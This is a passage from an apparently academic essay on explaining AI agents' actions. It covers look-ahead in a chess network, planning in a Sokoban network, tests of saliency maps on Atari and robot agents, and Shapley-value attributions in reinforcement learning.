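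The word "reason" can also be used in a much weaker sense. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) treats a network's individual neurons as reasons for or against an output. The method computes these reasons from forward passes alone, and changing a neuron then alters the output in the expected direction. This helps trace the network's computation, but a neuron that detects glare and pushes the car towards braking would presumably count as a reason for braking, even though glare does not justify braking.

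An explanation can be faithful without settling whether the policy is an agent. If the child was the reason the car braked, the car should also brake for a child in a dull coat, a child on a scooter and a child whom only the lidar detects, and an empty jacket hanging by the road should make no difference. If these predictions hold, "it braked because there was a child in the road" is true and informative. A sceptic who calls the child a mere cause can accept all of these predictions, but is right to object if the explanation adds that the car was concerned for the child. A reason in Davidson's sense includes wanting something, and braking at the right times is weak evidence that a policy wants anything.

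### "Because it was rewarded in training"

Engineers sometimes answer differently, saying that the car braked because training rewarded braking in such situations. In Sandis's terms, a machine's programming is a structuring cause, which explains why the machine responds to certain things in a certain way. The environment supplies the triggering cause, which explains why it responds now. For the car, training is a structuring cause and the child stepping out is the trigger.

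Years of practice explain why a catcher runs well, but a catcher asked "Why did you run back?" would not normally answer "Because my coach used to praise me for it." The praise affects the catcher today only through the skill it helped to build, and it was not a reason to run back for this ball.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by rewards and penalties, adjusting the network's constants so that actions that led to reward become more likely. The policy might learn to detect what earns reward and to act on that, but training does not guarantee that it represents reward, let alone pursues it. The same record of rewards is compatible with either kind of policy, so showing that a policy brakes in order to be rewarded would take evidence about the policy itself.

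If pedestrians appeared in training only when the car ahead was braking, an engineer can't tell from the training record whether the policy brakes for pedestrians or brakes when the car ahead does. The record still helps the engineer choose which replay to try first, namely one with a pedestrian and no car ahead.

### Future moves in a chess network

The reasons discussed so far are ones a system may respond to without weighing them. But a forward pass through a large network has many steps, and some of them might amount to consulting reasons. The most detailed evidence comes from games, where researchers know what a good player would have to consider.

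*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. The full engine searches through possible continuations before it moves, but the paper examines only its policy network, which takes a position and outputs a probability for every legal move in one forward pass. Even without search, the policy network reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

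In one of the chess puzzles, White can win only by moving a knight to g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A human player would sacrifice the knight because it leads to checkmate. The network might do so for the same reason, or it might have learned that knight moves like this one tend to be good.

The network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes it possible to look for the rook move at h4. The researchers used activation patching, a kind of intervention that copies activations from one forward pass into another:

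1. Run the network on the puzzle and note the probability it gives to the correct first move.
2. Make a slightly altered board, for example by adding or removing a piece, so that the network prefers a different move.
3. Run the network on the altered board and save its activations.
4. Run the original puzzle again, but at one layer replace the activations for one square with the saved ones, and let the rest of the pass continue normally.
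5. Measure how far support for the correct move falls, then repeat for other squares and layers.

If support falls sharply, the replaced activations held information about the original board that the network needed. The choice of altered board matters because a drastic change would disturb almost everything. Jenner and colleagues looked for small changes that strongly affected the strong network's preferred move but barely affected a weaker network's output. Simple rules of thumb should mostly miss such changes.

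They measured support in log odds. For a move with probability p, this is

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

In the tenth of the network's 15 layers, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. The researchers also patched, in each puzzle, the most influential of the squares that had no obvious part in the result. This lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce the probability from 50% to about 37%.

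The important square changes during the pass. In early layers it is the one where the two boards differ, in the middle layers h4 becomes important, and by the last layers g6 matters most. This suggests that information about the rook move travels to the square of the knight move. The network is a transformer, which moves information between squares through components called attention heads. In one head, a single number controls how much information flows from the third move's square to the first move's. Setting this number to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 such numbers to zero together had much less effect.

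Other attention heads follow the way particular pieces move. Rook heads, for example, link squares a rook could travel between. When the researchers blocked information from leaving the third move's square through the heads for the piece that would be standing there, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles in this test. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to use what the piece could do after its future move, which in the example is to give checkmate.

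A probe given the square where the first move would land identified the third move's square with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 15% on an untrained copy of the network, so most of this information came from training.

These results apply to unusual positions. Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that the network solved and the weaker network did not. Sacrifices are overrepresented among them, and the effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. The researchers could not say for certain why the squares of the opponent's reply mattered so little. They found that the network represents the checkmate and depends on it, but because they studied one line of play at a time, they did not test whether the network compares that line with another.

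### Looking further ahead and at alternatives

A follow-up study, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), tested the same network on 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves, each leading to a different third move. The network gave each first move a probability of about one half. When Cruz patched the square of the third move in one line, the network often became more likely to choose the first move of the other line.

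The result shows that the choice depends on what lies ahead in both lines. The network could produce this result without a separate step that compares them, because the probabilities of all legal moves add up to one, so whatever lowers support for one move automatically raises the share of the rest. A person weighing two plans would react similarly on finding a flaw in one, but the network may simply favor the move with more support.

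Cruz also tested whether the network looked further ahead. In most types of puzzle, its choice was sensitive to the squares of the fifth move, counting both players' moves. Probes could also detect some information about the seventh move, which was weak but better than what a probe could get from a random network. The mechanism varied with the type of position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had singled out was most important when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, especially when checkmate was near. In puzzles where all three moves landed on different squares, no single head mattered much.

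This patchwork makes it harder to say what the network is doing. Cruz concedes that the experiments cannot definitively separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. But an explanation may be faithful without settling that question. If a network sacrifices a knight, and its choice depends on activations that represent the coming checkmate, then "because it leads to checkmate" is a fair account of the move, even if the network connects the sacrifice to the checkmate through a learned pattern.

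The chess network is also a problem for attempts to define agency by training. Butlin, in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, because that training responds to the effects of their outputs, whereas systems trained by supervised learning (copying given answers) are not. Jenner and colleagues report that this version of the chess network was trained by supervised learning on the search results of an earlier model. By Butlin's criterion it is not an agent, although its moves depend on what they lead to. Another view in the philosophy of AI holds that only systems that search forward with a model of their environment can act for reasons, a criterion based on what the system does now. I think this is a disagreement about agency, and experiments on the finished network can go ahead without resolving it.

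### Plans in a box-pushing network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid until each stands on a target. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) studies a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning. The network runs its three layers three times before each action, a fixed amount of computation, so its actions are fast decisions. Unlike the chess network, it carries activations over from one action to the next, so it can form a plan over several steps.

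The study defines a plan as a sequence of future actions. The network counts as using a plan if a simple probe can read those actions from its activations, and if changing the activations changes the actions to match. The best probe predicted which way boxes would move up to 50 steps ahead, with over 90% accuracy. When the researchers edited the activations to indicate a different direction for a box, the network acted accordingly in 49.3% of cases. In some of the failures, the new direction would have left a box stuck. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked.

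Another probe predicted the player's own path fairly well, but editing the activations with it changed the player's direction in only 7.1% of cases. An explanation based on that probe alone could have described the upcoming path correctly while citing activations that had little influence on the next step.

Letting the network process the opening position for six extra steps before its first move raised its success rate by 4.7%. Without them, it tended to push the first box onto a target too early. The network also sometimes moved in circles before pushing anything, even though every step carries a small penalty. Its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that training favoured circling because it gave the network time to improve its plan. This is a good explanation of how the behaviour arose in training, but it leaves open whether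 anything in the network represents a need for more time.

The researchers found little sign of search, which they define as producing several plans, estimating how well each would turn out and choosing the best. They could not find activations that represented the value of a plan, but had low confidence in this negative result.

A year later, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) showed much of how the network builds its plans. The network stores them in "path channels", grids of activations laid over the board. Each basic channel stands for one direction. A high number at a square in the "right" channel means a box on that square will later move right.

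The network starts short stretches of path next to the boxes and the targets. It then extends each stretch one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, using small filters that it applies in the same way at every square. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. When a path runs into an obstacle, the same filters carry the negative activations back along the path and erase its last few steps, so another route can take over. Where paths conflict, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other.

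The researchers tested this account by intervening on the network. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still caused a drop of 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. Editing the box channels changed the next action as intended in 86.3% of cases, and editing the channels that hold the next action did so in about 99%. When the researchers strengthened the path-extending filters by a factor of 1.4, the network solved a level on a 40-by-40 grid, although it had trained on 10-by-10 grids. They found similar channels and filters in four other networks they had trained separately.

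This mechanism comes closer to consulting reasons than anything in the chess studies. Before it pushes the box, the network represents a route, meets an obstacle and replaces part of the route. An explanation such as "it went round because the direct route was blocked" could be faithful to these steps even though the network produces no words. The routes compete by strength of activation, but nobody has shown that this strength represents how good a route is, so whether the network also weighs the routes depends on what counts as weighing.

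### What about other policies?

Chess puzzles and Sokoban levels are hard to solve without looking ahead, so these two networks were more likely than most to learn to plan. The chess network was also trained on the results of search, which it could learn to imitate. An emergency stop doesn't require the same foresight, because a driving policy can brake for a child well enough by responding to the child's position and speed, without representing what would happen if it swerved instead. Merging into heavy traffic may require more planning. Some language models settle on a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it, which suggests that planning also occurs outside board games.

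Researchers also had a good idea where a future move might be stored in these games, because both networks keep activations for each square of the board. They will often lack this advantage elsewhere. A driving network, for example, may not store information about a possible swerve in a predictable place, so failing to find it would be weak evidence that the network never considered swerving.

So we cannot infer from a decision's speed whether a system consulted reasons, and we cannot assume that a result for one network holds for another. To support the claim that a car weighed swerving against braking, engineers would have to find activations that represent where the swerve would lead. They would then have to change those activations, for instance by patching in activations from a replay with a clear lane beside the car, and see whether the car swerved.

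## Do heat maps of what a policy responds to explain its actions?

Researchers had to know where to look to find plans inside the chess and Sokoban networks, but they can make a heat map without knowing this. A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected a policy's output, so an engineer could see whether a car's network responded to the child or to glare on the road. Researchers call these pictures saliency maps, and the score behind each coloured spot is an attribution. Saliency maps are the most popular way to explain single actions by their inputs. Saulières counts 54 works that look for the features behind an agent's action, and 32 of them use saliency maps.

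### Four ways to make a map

The simplest method uses gradients. Let f be the score that the network gives to the chosen action, and xᵢ the brightness of pixel i. The gradient

∂f / ∂xᵢ

is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter and the rest of the image stays the same. One backward calculation through the network gives this number for every pixel. Because it describes only tiny changes, it can miss a large effect. If the score for braking has levelled off near its maximum, slightly altering the child's pixels may change almost nothing, although removing the child would cancel the braking.

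A second method damages part of the image and measures how the output changes. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, did this with blur, for agents that had learned Atari video games by reinforcement learning. To blur a frame I around the point (i, j), they computed

Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here A is a blurred copy of the whole frame, and M is a mask that is close to 1 at the chosen point and fades to 0 within a few pixels. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, so the result is blurred near the point and sharp elsewhere. The saliency of the point is

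S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(Φ(I, i, j))‖²

where π(I) is the list of scores the network gives to all possible actions, before it turns them into probabilities. In words, S is half the sum of the squared changes in those scores. Greydanus and colleagues repeated the calculation for points five pixels apart, which takes about 256 extra forward passes for a frame of 80 by 80 pixels.

Other researchers cover whole objects. A program finds each object by comparing the frame with small template images, paints over it with the background colour and measures how much the estimated value of the action changes. Saulières reproduces such a map for a Ms. Pac-Man agent that moved right. The map highlighted Ms. Pac-Man and the pills on the path to the right, but not the icon for a remaining life. Maps of objects are easier to read than maps of scattered pixels, but they can only show objects for which someone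 has supplied a template.

The last method reads attention weights, the kind of numbers that controlled the flow of information between squares in the chess network. About half of the 32 works in Saulières' survey rely on attention. To map what a robot model attends to, *VLA-Trace* (2026) averages the weights from the positions where the model computes its action to each patch of the camera image. Reading the weights changes nothing in the network, so this method can show that information flowed from a patch, but not that the action depended on it.

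### The ball that did not light up

Greydanus and colleagues used their blur maps to interpret an agent that won over 95% of its games of Pong, often with a shot the built-in opponent could not return. While the agent lined up this shot, the maps were bright on its own paddle and almost dark on the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because this opponent was completely predictable. From watching it play, they had thought the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top.

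Their formula allows another explanation, because the network has a memory and the method blurs only the newest frame. If the network had stored the ball's course from earlier frames, blurring the ball would change little even if the agent relied heavily on the ball. In a preliminary test in the same study, weakening the memory changed the Pong agent's output most just before the ball reached the paddle, which fits this explanation. But Greydanus and colleagues warn that the agent might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. Changing the ball's course mid-rally would help decide between the two explanations.

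### Forty-six claims and three tests

Explanations like this one often went untested. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about agents. These papers made 46 claims, all of which treated the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 of which went on to explain its behaviour. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. Some would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent in a racing game "celebrates in advance" when it is close to its goal.

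Atrey and colleagues proposed and tested three explanations. Two came from watching the maps during play, and the third was already popular among researchers. They used ToyBox, a version of some Atari games that lets an experimenter set the score or the positions of objects and then draws the matching picture.

The popular explanation concerned Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A ball that gets through a tunnel in the wall bounces around above the bricks and destroys many of them. Heat maps are often bright around such a tunnel, which seems to show that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the brightness should follow the tunnel when it moves. Atrey and colleagues shifted the wall sideways and found that the tunnel got dimmer as it moved left and brighter as it moved right. Because the paddle had been on the right, they also tried moving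 the ball and paddle to the far left, and separately mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together. Neither change restored the original pattern.

So the brightness depended on where the tunnel was on the screen. That undermines the general claim about tunnels, but the map may still have been correct about which pixels mattered in each frame. For instance, an agent could have learned to use tunnels on only one side. The experiment also measured brightness, not where the agent sent the ball, so it tests what people inferred from the map more directly than it tests the agent's aim.

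The second case came from Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The heat maps often showed the displayed score as brightly as the player's figure, as if the agent used it to keep its place in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues changed the number on the screen in four ways: resetting it to zero every so often, replacing it with random values, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. All four changed how much reward the agent collected, typically because it died early, and some did more harm than others. Yet the score's brightness on the maps stayed nearly the same. For the object maps, the correlations between changes in brightness and changes in reward were only 0.04 to 0.27, and even the highest accounts for less than 8% of the variation.

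The maps correctly highlighted the score as important, since tampering with it made the agent play worse. But they looked much the same whether the agent was playing well or badly, so they showed little about how it used the score.

The third explanation was that the agent watches for nearby enemies, which seemed to get brighter on the heat maps as they approached. In the object maps, brightness had no consistent relation to distance. Atrey and colleagues report the same for the blur maps, but their figures show a weak relation there. During ordinary play, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when they were closer, with correlations between distance and brightness of −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13. The observers' impression therefore had some basis in the blur maps, but distance probably didn't make the enemies brighter.

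### Pictures the game could never produce

Atrey and colleagues also object to the way most saliency maps are made. A game first updates its state, including the ball's position, and then draws a picture of that state. Blurring alters only the finished picture. Pong always draws a sharp ball, so blurred balls never appeared in training, and nothing in training determined how the network should respond to one. If blurring the ball changes the scores a lot, the ball may have mattered, or the network may just be reacting to a strange image.

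Greydanus and colleagues describe the blur as making the policy less certain where the ball is. A network that has only seen sharp balls has had no opportunity to learn that a smear means uncertainty, though a person might well see it that way. They chose blur because a grey square adds colours and edges of its own, which is a more obvious form of the same problem. Gradients have this problem too, because changing an image in the direction of the gradient tends to produce something unrealistic.

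Blurring also can't reveal the importance of a completely uniform area. The blurred copy of such an area is the same as the original, so S is zero there. Suppose a car swerves because the next lane is empty. A stretch of plain grey road in that lane would stay dark on the map, even though its emptiness made the swerve possible.

One remedy is to change the scene instead of the picture, as ToyBox does and as driving researchers do when they remove an object from a recorded scene. Another is to train the agent on damaged inputs. *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes agents that learned Connect Four while researchers randomly hid the colours of some pieces, so hidden pieces were a normal input. This would also help methods based on Shapley values, which must hide inputs to divide credit for an action among them. But it requires training a new agent,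 and an explanation of that agent may not hold for the one already in use.

### Testing the maps themselves

If the type of damage affects the result, maps made in different ways should disagree. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) compared five ways of making such maps, using agents for four games, in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. They first scrambled the network's learned parameters layer by layer, starting with the output layer, which most directly determines the action. A map that reflects what the network learned should then change a great deal. When they scrambled only the output layer, the blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues changed less than most of the others.

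Huber and colleagues traced this to the formula for S, which counts changes in the scores of all actions. Suppose an agent has four actions and blurring a spot raises each score by 1. Then S = ½(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2, so the map highlights that spot. But the agent's behaviour would not change, because the action probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. When Huber and colleagues counted only the change in the chosen action's score, the maps depended much more on what the network had learned.

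Their second test started with a fully covered frame and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1% of the picture, beginning with the brightest on the map. If the map is right, the network's original output should return quickly. No method did well under all conditions. In Pac-Man, when the covering was black, maps made with black patches scored 3.08 and random maps scored 0.53. When the covering was random noise, the same black-patch maps scored 0.54 and the random ones 0.85. Using grey patches reversed the pattern. The results varied widely from frame to frame, but overall they support Huber and colleagues' conclusion that such a map shows how sensitive the agent is to one particular kind of damage.

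Covering any part of an image can disrupt a policy, because the picture becomes unfamiliar. *GRAF-VLA* (2026) controls for this when testing heat maps for robot models. It covers the heat map's brightest regions while the robot is working and compares the result with covering random regions of the same size. Only disruption beyond that caused by covering the random regions counts as evidence for the map.

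### Heat maps for robots

Many recent robot models use attention, so heat maps are easy to produce. *WorldGuide* (2026) shows maps that peak where a gripper touches a stapler or a switch, and describes them as "explaining its strong generalization" across scenes and tasks. The maps are plausible because people would look at the same places. However, a robot could attend to the switch and still guide its gripper with information from somewhere else.

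*Embodied Interpretability* (2026) gives an example of such a mismatch in the robot model π0.5. While the robot closed a jar, the model's attention spread widely over irrelevant background textures. Scores based on interventions highlighted the robot's arm, gripper fingers and the lid. An engineer with only the attention map might have wrongly concluded that the model was relying on the background.

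Attention is much better evidence when researchers change it and observe the result, as Jenner and colleagues did with the chess network. Such experiments are slow on large models, so researchers often use gradients to estimate their results. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) checked these estimates against real interventions on activations. The estimates were close for the robot model GR00T N1.7, but not for π0.5, especially in its early layers.

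A heat map that highlights the right place does not guarantee a good action. *Do Navigation VLA Models Ground What They Are Told?* (2026) scores the heat map and the movement separately for robots that follow directions. One category covers cases where the heat map falls on the correct landmark but the robot moves wrongly.

### A console with known wiring

Researchers who test a heat map usually don't independently know what the correct map would look like. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) aim to provide a system for which the correct map can be known. They rebuilt the Atari 2600 console as a program in which every step is known and through which gradients can be computed. On all 64 games they tested, its memory and picture exactly matched those of a reference emulator in every frame.

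The idea goes back to a 2017 study by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor closely related to the one in this console. Maier and colleagues recount that the methods found structure that looked meaningful but did not recover how the chip is organised. Gradient methods could not be tried on that chip, but they can be on the new console.

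The first demonstration uses Space Invaders, where a joystick moves a cannon left and right. A correct map of what the joystick affects should highlight the edges of the cannon. The ordinary gradient was zero everywhere, as if the joystick had no effect on the screen, because the console stores the cannon's column as a whole number. A tiny change in the joystick signal leaves that number the same, although a full push moves the cannon.

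Maier and colleagues then replaced this jump with a smooth approximation, and the entire gradient for a push to the right fell on the cannon. They also used the method in reverse, to find which joystick signal would move the cannon right. It gave equal and opposite values for right and left, and zero for up and down, as it should.

The console experiment shows that a gradient can completely miss a real cause and that a suitable repair can recover it. The researchers knew where a repair was needed because they knew the machine's wiring, but nobody would know this for a trained driving policy. They have not yet ranked any attribution methods, and they explained the machine that runs the game, not a trained agent that plays it. The repaired gradients are substitutes for the true ones, which are zero or undefined wherever the machine makes a jump. Even a method that did well on the console would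 need further tests on trained networks, which may be organised very differently from a program that people wrote.

### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Atrey and colleagues call saliency maps an exploratory tool, meaning that a map can suggest an explanation that an experiment then has to test. They do not recommend giving up the maps, and there is good evidence that maps can suggest such explanations.

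Greydanus and colleagues tested whether their maps would show a cause they had planted. They trained some agents on frames in which a few pixels at the top revealed an expert's next move, and control agents on frames with random values there. The researchers could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the maps clearly distinguished them in all three games. The maps also helped 31 students judge which of two Breakout agents had the more robust strategy. After watching plain videos, 35.5% correctly chose the control agent, and 58.1% did after watching videos with maps added. All the students saw the plain videos first, so a second viewing may account for part of the improvement.

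A planted hint is easy for a heat map to pick out because it is separate from the rest of the game and gives the answer away. One of the three claims tested in Atrey and colleagues' survey is closer to ordinary practice. Heat maps had suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent was memorising positions, so the researchers placed an extra pellet next to a route it had learned in training. The agent left the pellet and made its usual moves.

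*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) makes the most systematic case for maps. It adds up the saliency on each object over 50 frames, rather than interpreting single pictures, and tracks the totals through training. The paper uses "attention" to mean saliency, whether or not the network has attention weights. In Breakout, the agents' saliency shifted early in training from the bricks to the ball and paddle under all four algorithms tested. Under two of the algorithms, it later shifted back to the bricks, which ended up with about 60% of the total, compared with about 20% under the other two.

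Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. The agents whose maps had high totals for bricks lost nearly all their reward at some points in training, while the others played about as well as before. Recolouring the score and the wall, which covered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. The new colours were unfamiliar to every agent, so unfamiliarity alone cannot explain the difference between them. Three other mapping methods also showed heavy reliance on bricks.

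Another of their tests is less convincing. In a simulated task, agents moved an arm to press buttons, and the maps suggested that they relied more on their sense of the arm's position than on seeing the buttons. Beylier and colleagues trained new agents with buttons that moved around, and these agents gave the buttons more weight. This shows that training affects what agents rely on. Moving the buttons and checking whether the original agents still reached for the old places would have been a more direct way to show that those agents had ignored the buttons.

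Heat maps also favour hypotheses about things that have a place in the image, because they can only highlight those things. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that adding up saliency by object can hide relations such as distance and speed. A heat map of what a ball catcher sees would presumably highlight the ball, but it would not show that the catcher responds to how fast the angle of gaze is changing, which an explanation of the run has to include.

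A mistaken hypothesis does little harm if someone tests it, but such tests were rare in the papers Atrey and colleagues surveyed. Of the 238 works on explaining reinforcement learning that Saulières examined more recently, only 55 compare their explanations with another method's. The same number include a user study, but Huber and colleagues point out that a user study may measure only how convincing a map looks.

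If the braking car's heat map is bright over the child, the engineers have good reason to start by replaying the scene without the child. They should not yet tell the passenger that the car braked for the child, because the bright patch also covers the child's reflective jacket.

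## Can an action be divided into shares owed to each input?

Suppose the car braked when a child was in the road and the brake lights of the car ahead were on. How much of the braking was due to the child, and how much to the lights? A heat map can't really show this. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, gives each input an exact number, and the numbers add up to the whole effect. But an engineer first has to decide exactly what the numbers should measure.

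### Sharing credit fairly

Lloyd Shapley introduced Shapley values in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate the method with a parliament of 100 members. Parties A and B have 49 seats each, and party C has 2. A vote needs a simple majority, so any two parties can win together but none can win alone. If the parties join a coalition one at a time in random order, the second to join always gives it a majority. Each party comes second in a third of the orders, so each gets a share of ⅓, even though C has only 2 seats.

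In general, let F be the set of players and v(C) the result that a group C achieves. The Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (|F| − |C| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over every group C that does not contain i, and |C| is the number of players in C. The first bracket is the fraction of joining orders in which exactly the members of C come before i. The second is what i adds by joining C. A player's share is therefore the average amount that player adds over all possible joining orders.

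Shapley proved that only this division satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(F) − v(∅), the difference between the result with all the players and the result with none.
- Linearity: if a game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's share is the same weighted sum of that player's shares in the two.
- Symmetry: two players who would add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
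- Nullity: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.

Without nullity, simply giving everyone an equal share would satisfy the other three.

To explain an action, researchers treat the inputs as players and the probability of the action as the result. For the car, v(C) is the probability that it would brake given only the inputs in C. But a network always receives all its inputs, so researchers have to define what "given only the inputs in C" means. They usually fill in the missing inputs with many possible values and average the policy's outputs.

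### When either cause is enough

Take a policy that brakes if it detects a pedestrian or brake lights. Each is present in a tenth of all scenes, independently of the other, and right now both are present. If the policy knew neither, it would brake with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. If it knew of either one, it would certainly brake. The pedestrian's share is

½ [(1 − 0.19) + (1 − 1)] = 0.405

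The first difference is the pedestrian's contribution when it is added before the lights. The second is its contribution when it is added after them, which is zero. The lights also get 0.405, so the two shares sum to 0.81, the full rise from 0.19 to 1.

Yet either the pedestrian or the lights alone would make the car brake in this scene, so removing just one would change nothing. So 0.405 is neither how much less likely the car would have been to brake without the pedestrian nor the probability that it braked for the pedestrian.

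A policy that brakes only if it detects both a pedestrian and brake lights won't brake if either is removed. Its probability of braking is 0.01 if neither is known to be present, 0.1 if one is, and 1 if both are, so each share is ½ [(0.1 − 0.01) + (1 − 0.1)] = 0.495. The two policies react in opposite ways to the pedestrian's removal, but their shares are not very different. The rarer pedestrians and brake lights are, the closer the shares for both policies get to 0.5.

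The shares also depend on scenes other than the present one. If brake lights were on in half of all scenes, the first policy's shares would drop to 0.225 each, even though the policy and the present scene were the same. This makes sense if the passenger wants to know why the car braked here when it usually doesn't, because braking is less unusual in heavy traffic. It makes less sense if the passenger only wants to know what the car responded to.

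### Actions, outcomes and predictions

The engineer must also choose what to divide. Many reinforcement learning systems have a value function, which estimates how much reward the policy will collect from a given state onwards. Several research groups have explained their agents by computing Shapley values for this function. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) argues that these values explain neither what an agent does nor how well it performs.

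One of their examples is an agent on a small grid, where going north is the best move from every square. The agent can expect a total reward of 8 from either square in the lower row and 9 from either square in the upper row. If it is in the lower row, learning this reduces the predicted reward from the average of 8.5 to 8, so the row gets a share of −0.5. Knowing the row improves the prediction but doesn't change the move or the reward, since the agent would have gone north and collected 8 anyway.

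In noughts and crosses, by contrast, a perfect player always draws against a perfect opponent, so the value function is zero everywhere. Every square therefore gets a share of zero, even when the opponent has two in a row and the agent must block.

The 2025 framework therefore keeps three things apart: the action, its outcome and predictions of that outcome. To divide an outcome, Beechey and colleagues work out what reward the agent would really collect if it acted on partial information in the present state and normally everywhere else. They apply this to a driverless car that follows road signs. At the first junction, the sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, but a left turn would lead to the destination just as quickly. At the second, the sign points left and says 2 miles, and a wrong turn takes the car off the map. Every turn costs 1 point, and arriving earns 10. The arrow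 and the distance each get the following shares:

| What the shares divide | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the turn the car takes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Points the car collects | 0 | 2.5 |
| Points an observer predicts | −0.25 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign affects which way the car turns but not how many points it collects. It also lowers the prediction, because a car that sees this sign still has two turns to make. At the second junction, a car that guessed would collect 4 points on average instead of 9, and the two parts of the sign share the credit for the 5-point difference.

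### What should replace a missing input?

The distance's share of the first turn is odd, because Beechey and colleagues describe this car as following the arrows and not using the distances. The distance gets credit because they draw missing inputs from their conditional distribution, which means averaging over the situations the car actually meets that match the known inputs. The car sees "10 miles" only on the sign that points right, so you can tell from the distance alone which way it will turn.

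A second toy policy shows how much depends on this choice. It brakes for pedestrians and ignores brake lights. In the data, pedestrians and brake lights appear together in a tenth of the scenes and never separately. Both are present in the current scene. The alternative method fills in missing inputs independently of the known ones.

| | Conditional filling-in | Independent filling-in |
|---|---|---|
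| Probability of braking, nothing known | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Only the pedestrian known | 1 | 1 |
| Only the lights known | 1 | 0.1 |
| Both known | 1 | 1 |
| **Pedestrian's share** | **0.45** | **0.9** |
| **Lights' share** | **0.45** | **0** |

The methods differ only when the lights alone are known. With conditional filling-in, the lights imply a pedestrian, so the car is certain to brake. With independent filling-in, a pedestrian is present only a tenth of the time, regardless of the lights.

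Both sets of shares are exact and satisfy Shapley's axioms. The 0.45 doesn't violate nullity, because the lights add information about the pedestrian under conditional filling-in. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that only the independent version guarantees a share of zero to an input that never changes the output.

So even an exactly computed share depends on which question someone chose to answer. Conditional shares measure how much each input helps an observer predict the action, while independent shares measure how much the policy's output depends on each input, averaged over ways of filling in the other inputs. A passenger who asks why the car braked probably wants something closer to independent shares, and would be misled to hear that half of the braking was due to lights that don't affect the policy's output.

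Independent filling-in, however, creates combinations that never occur, such as a pedestrian without brake lights, and a trained network may respond to them arbitrarily, as it may to a blurred ball. Beechey and colleagues mainly use the conditional method for this reason. They add that networks tend to use all their inputs to some degree, so irrelevant inputs are rare. This is a weak defence, because an input with a tiny influence on the policy could still get nearly half the credit. They do warn that Shapley values reveal neither causal mechanisms nor an agent's internal reasoning.

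### Calculating the shares

With n inputs, there are 2ⁿ groups to consider. Minesweeper on a 4-by-4 board has 16 inputs, and so 65,536 groups, with about 175,000 states to average over. Beechey and colleagues describe this as close to the limit for exact calculation. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no method that is efficient in every case.

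Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train networks to estimate the shares. One network learns what the policy would do on average when some inputs are missing, and another uses those estimates to learn the shares. They tested this on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 inputs and 53 states, where they could compute the correct shares. The average squared error fell below 0.01. Replacing the first network with single random samples halved the training time and gave more accurate shares.

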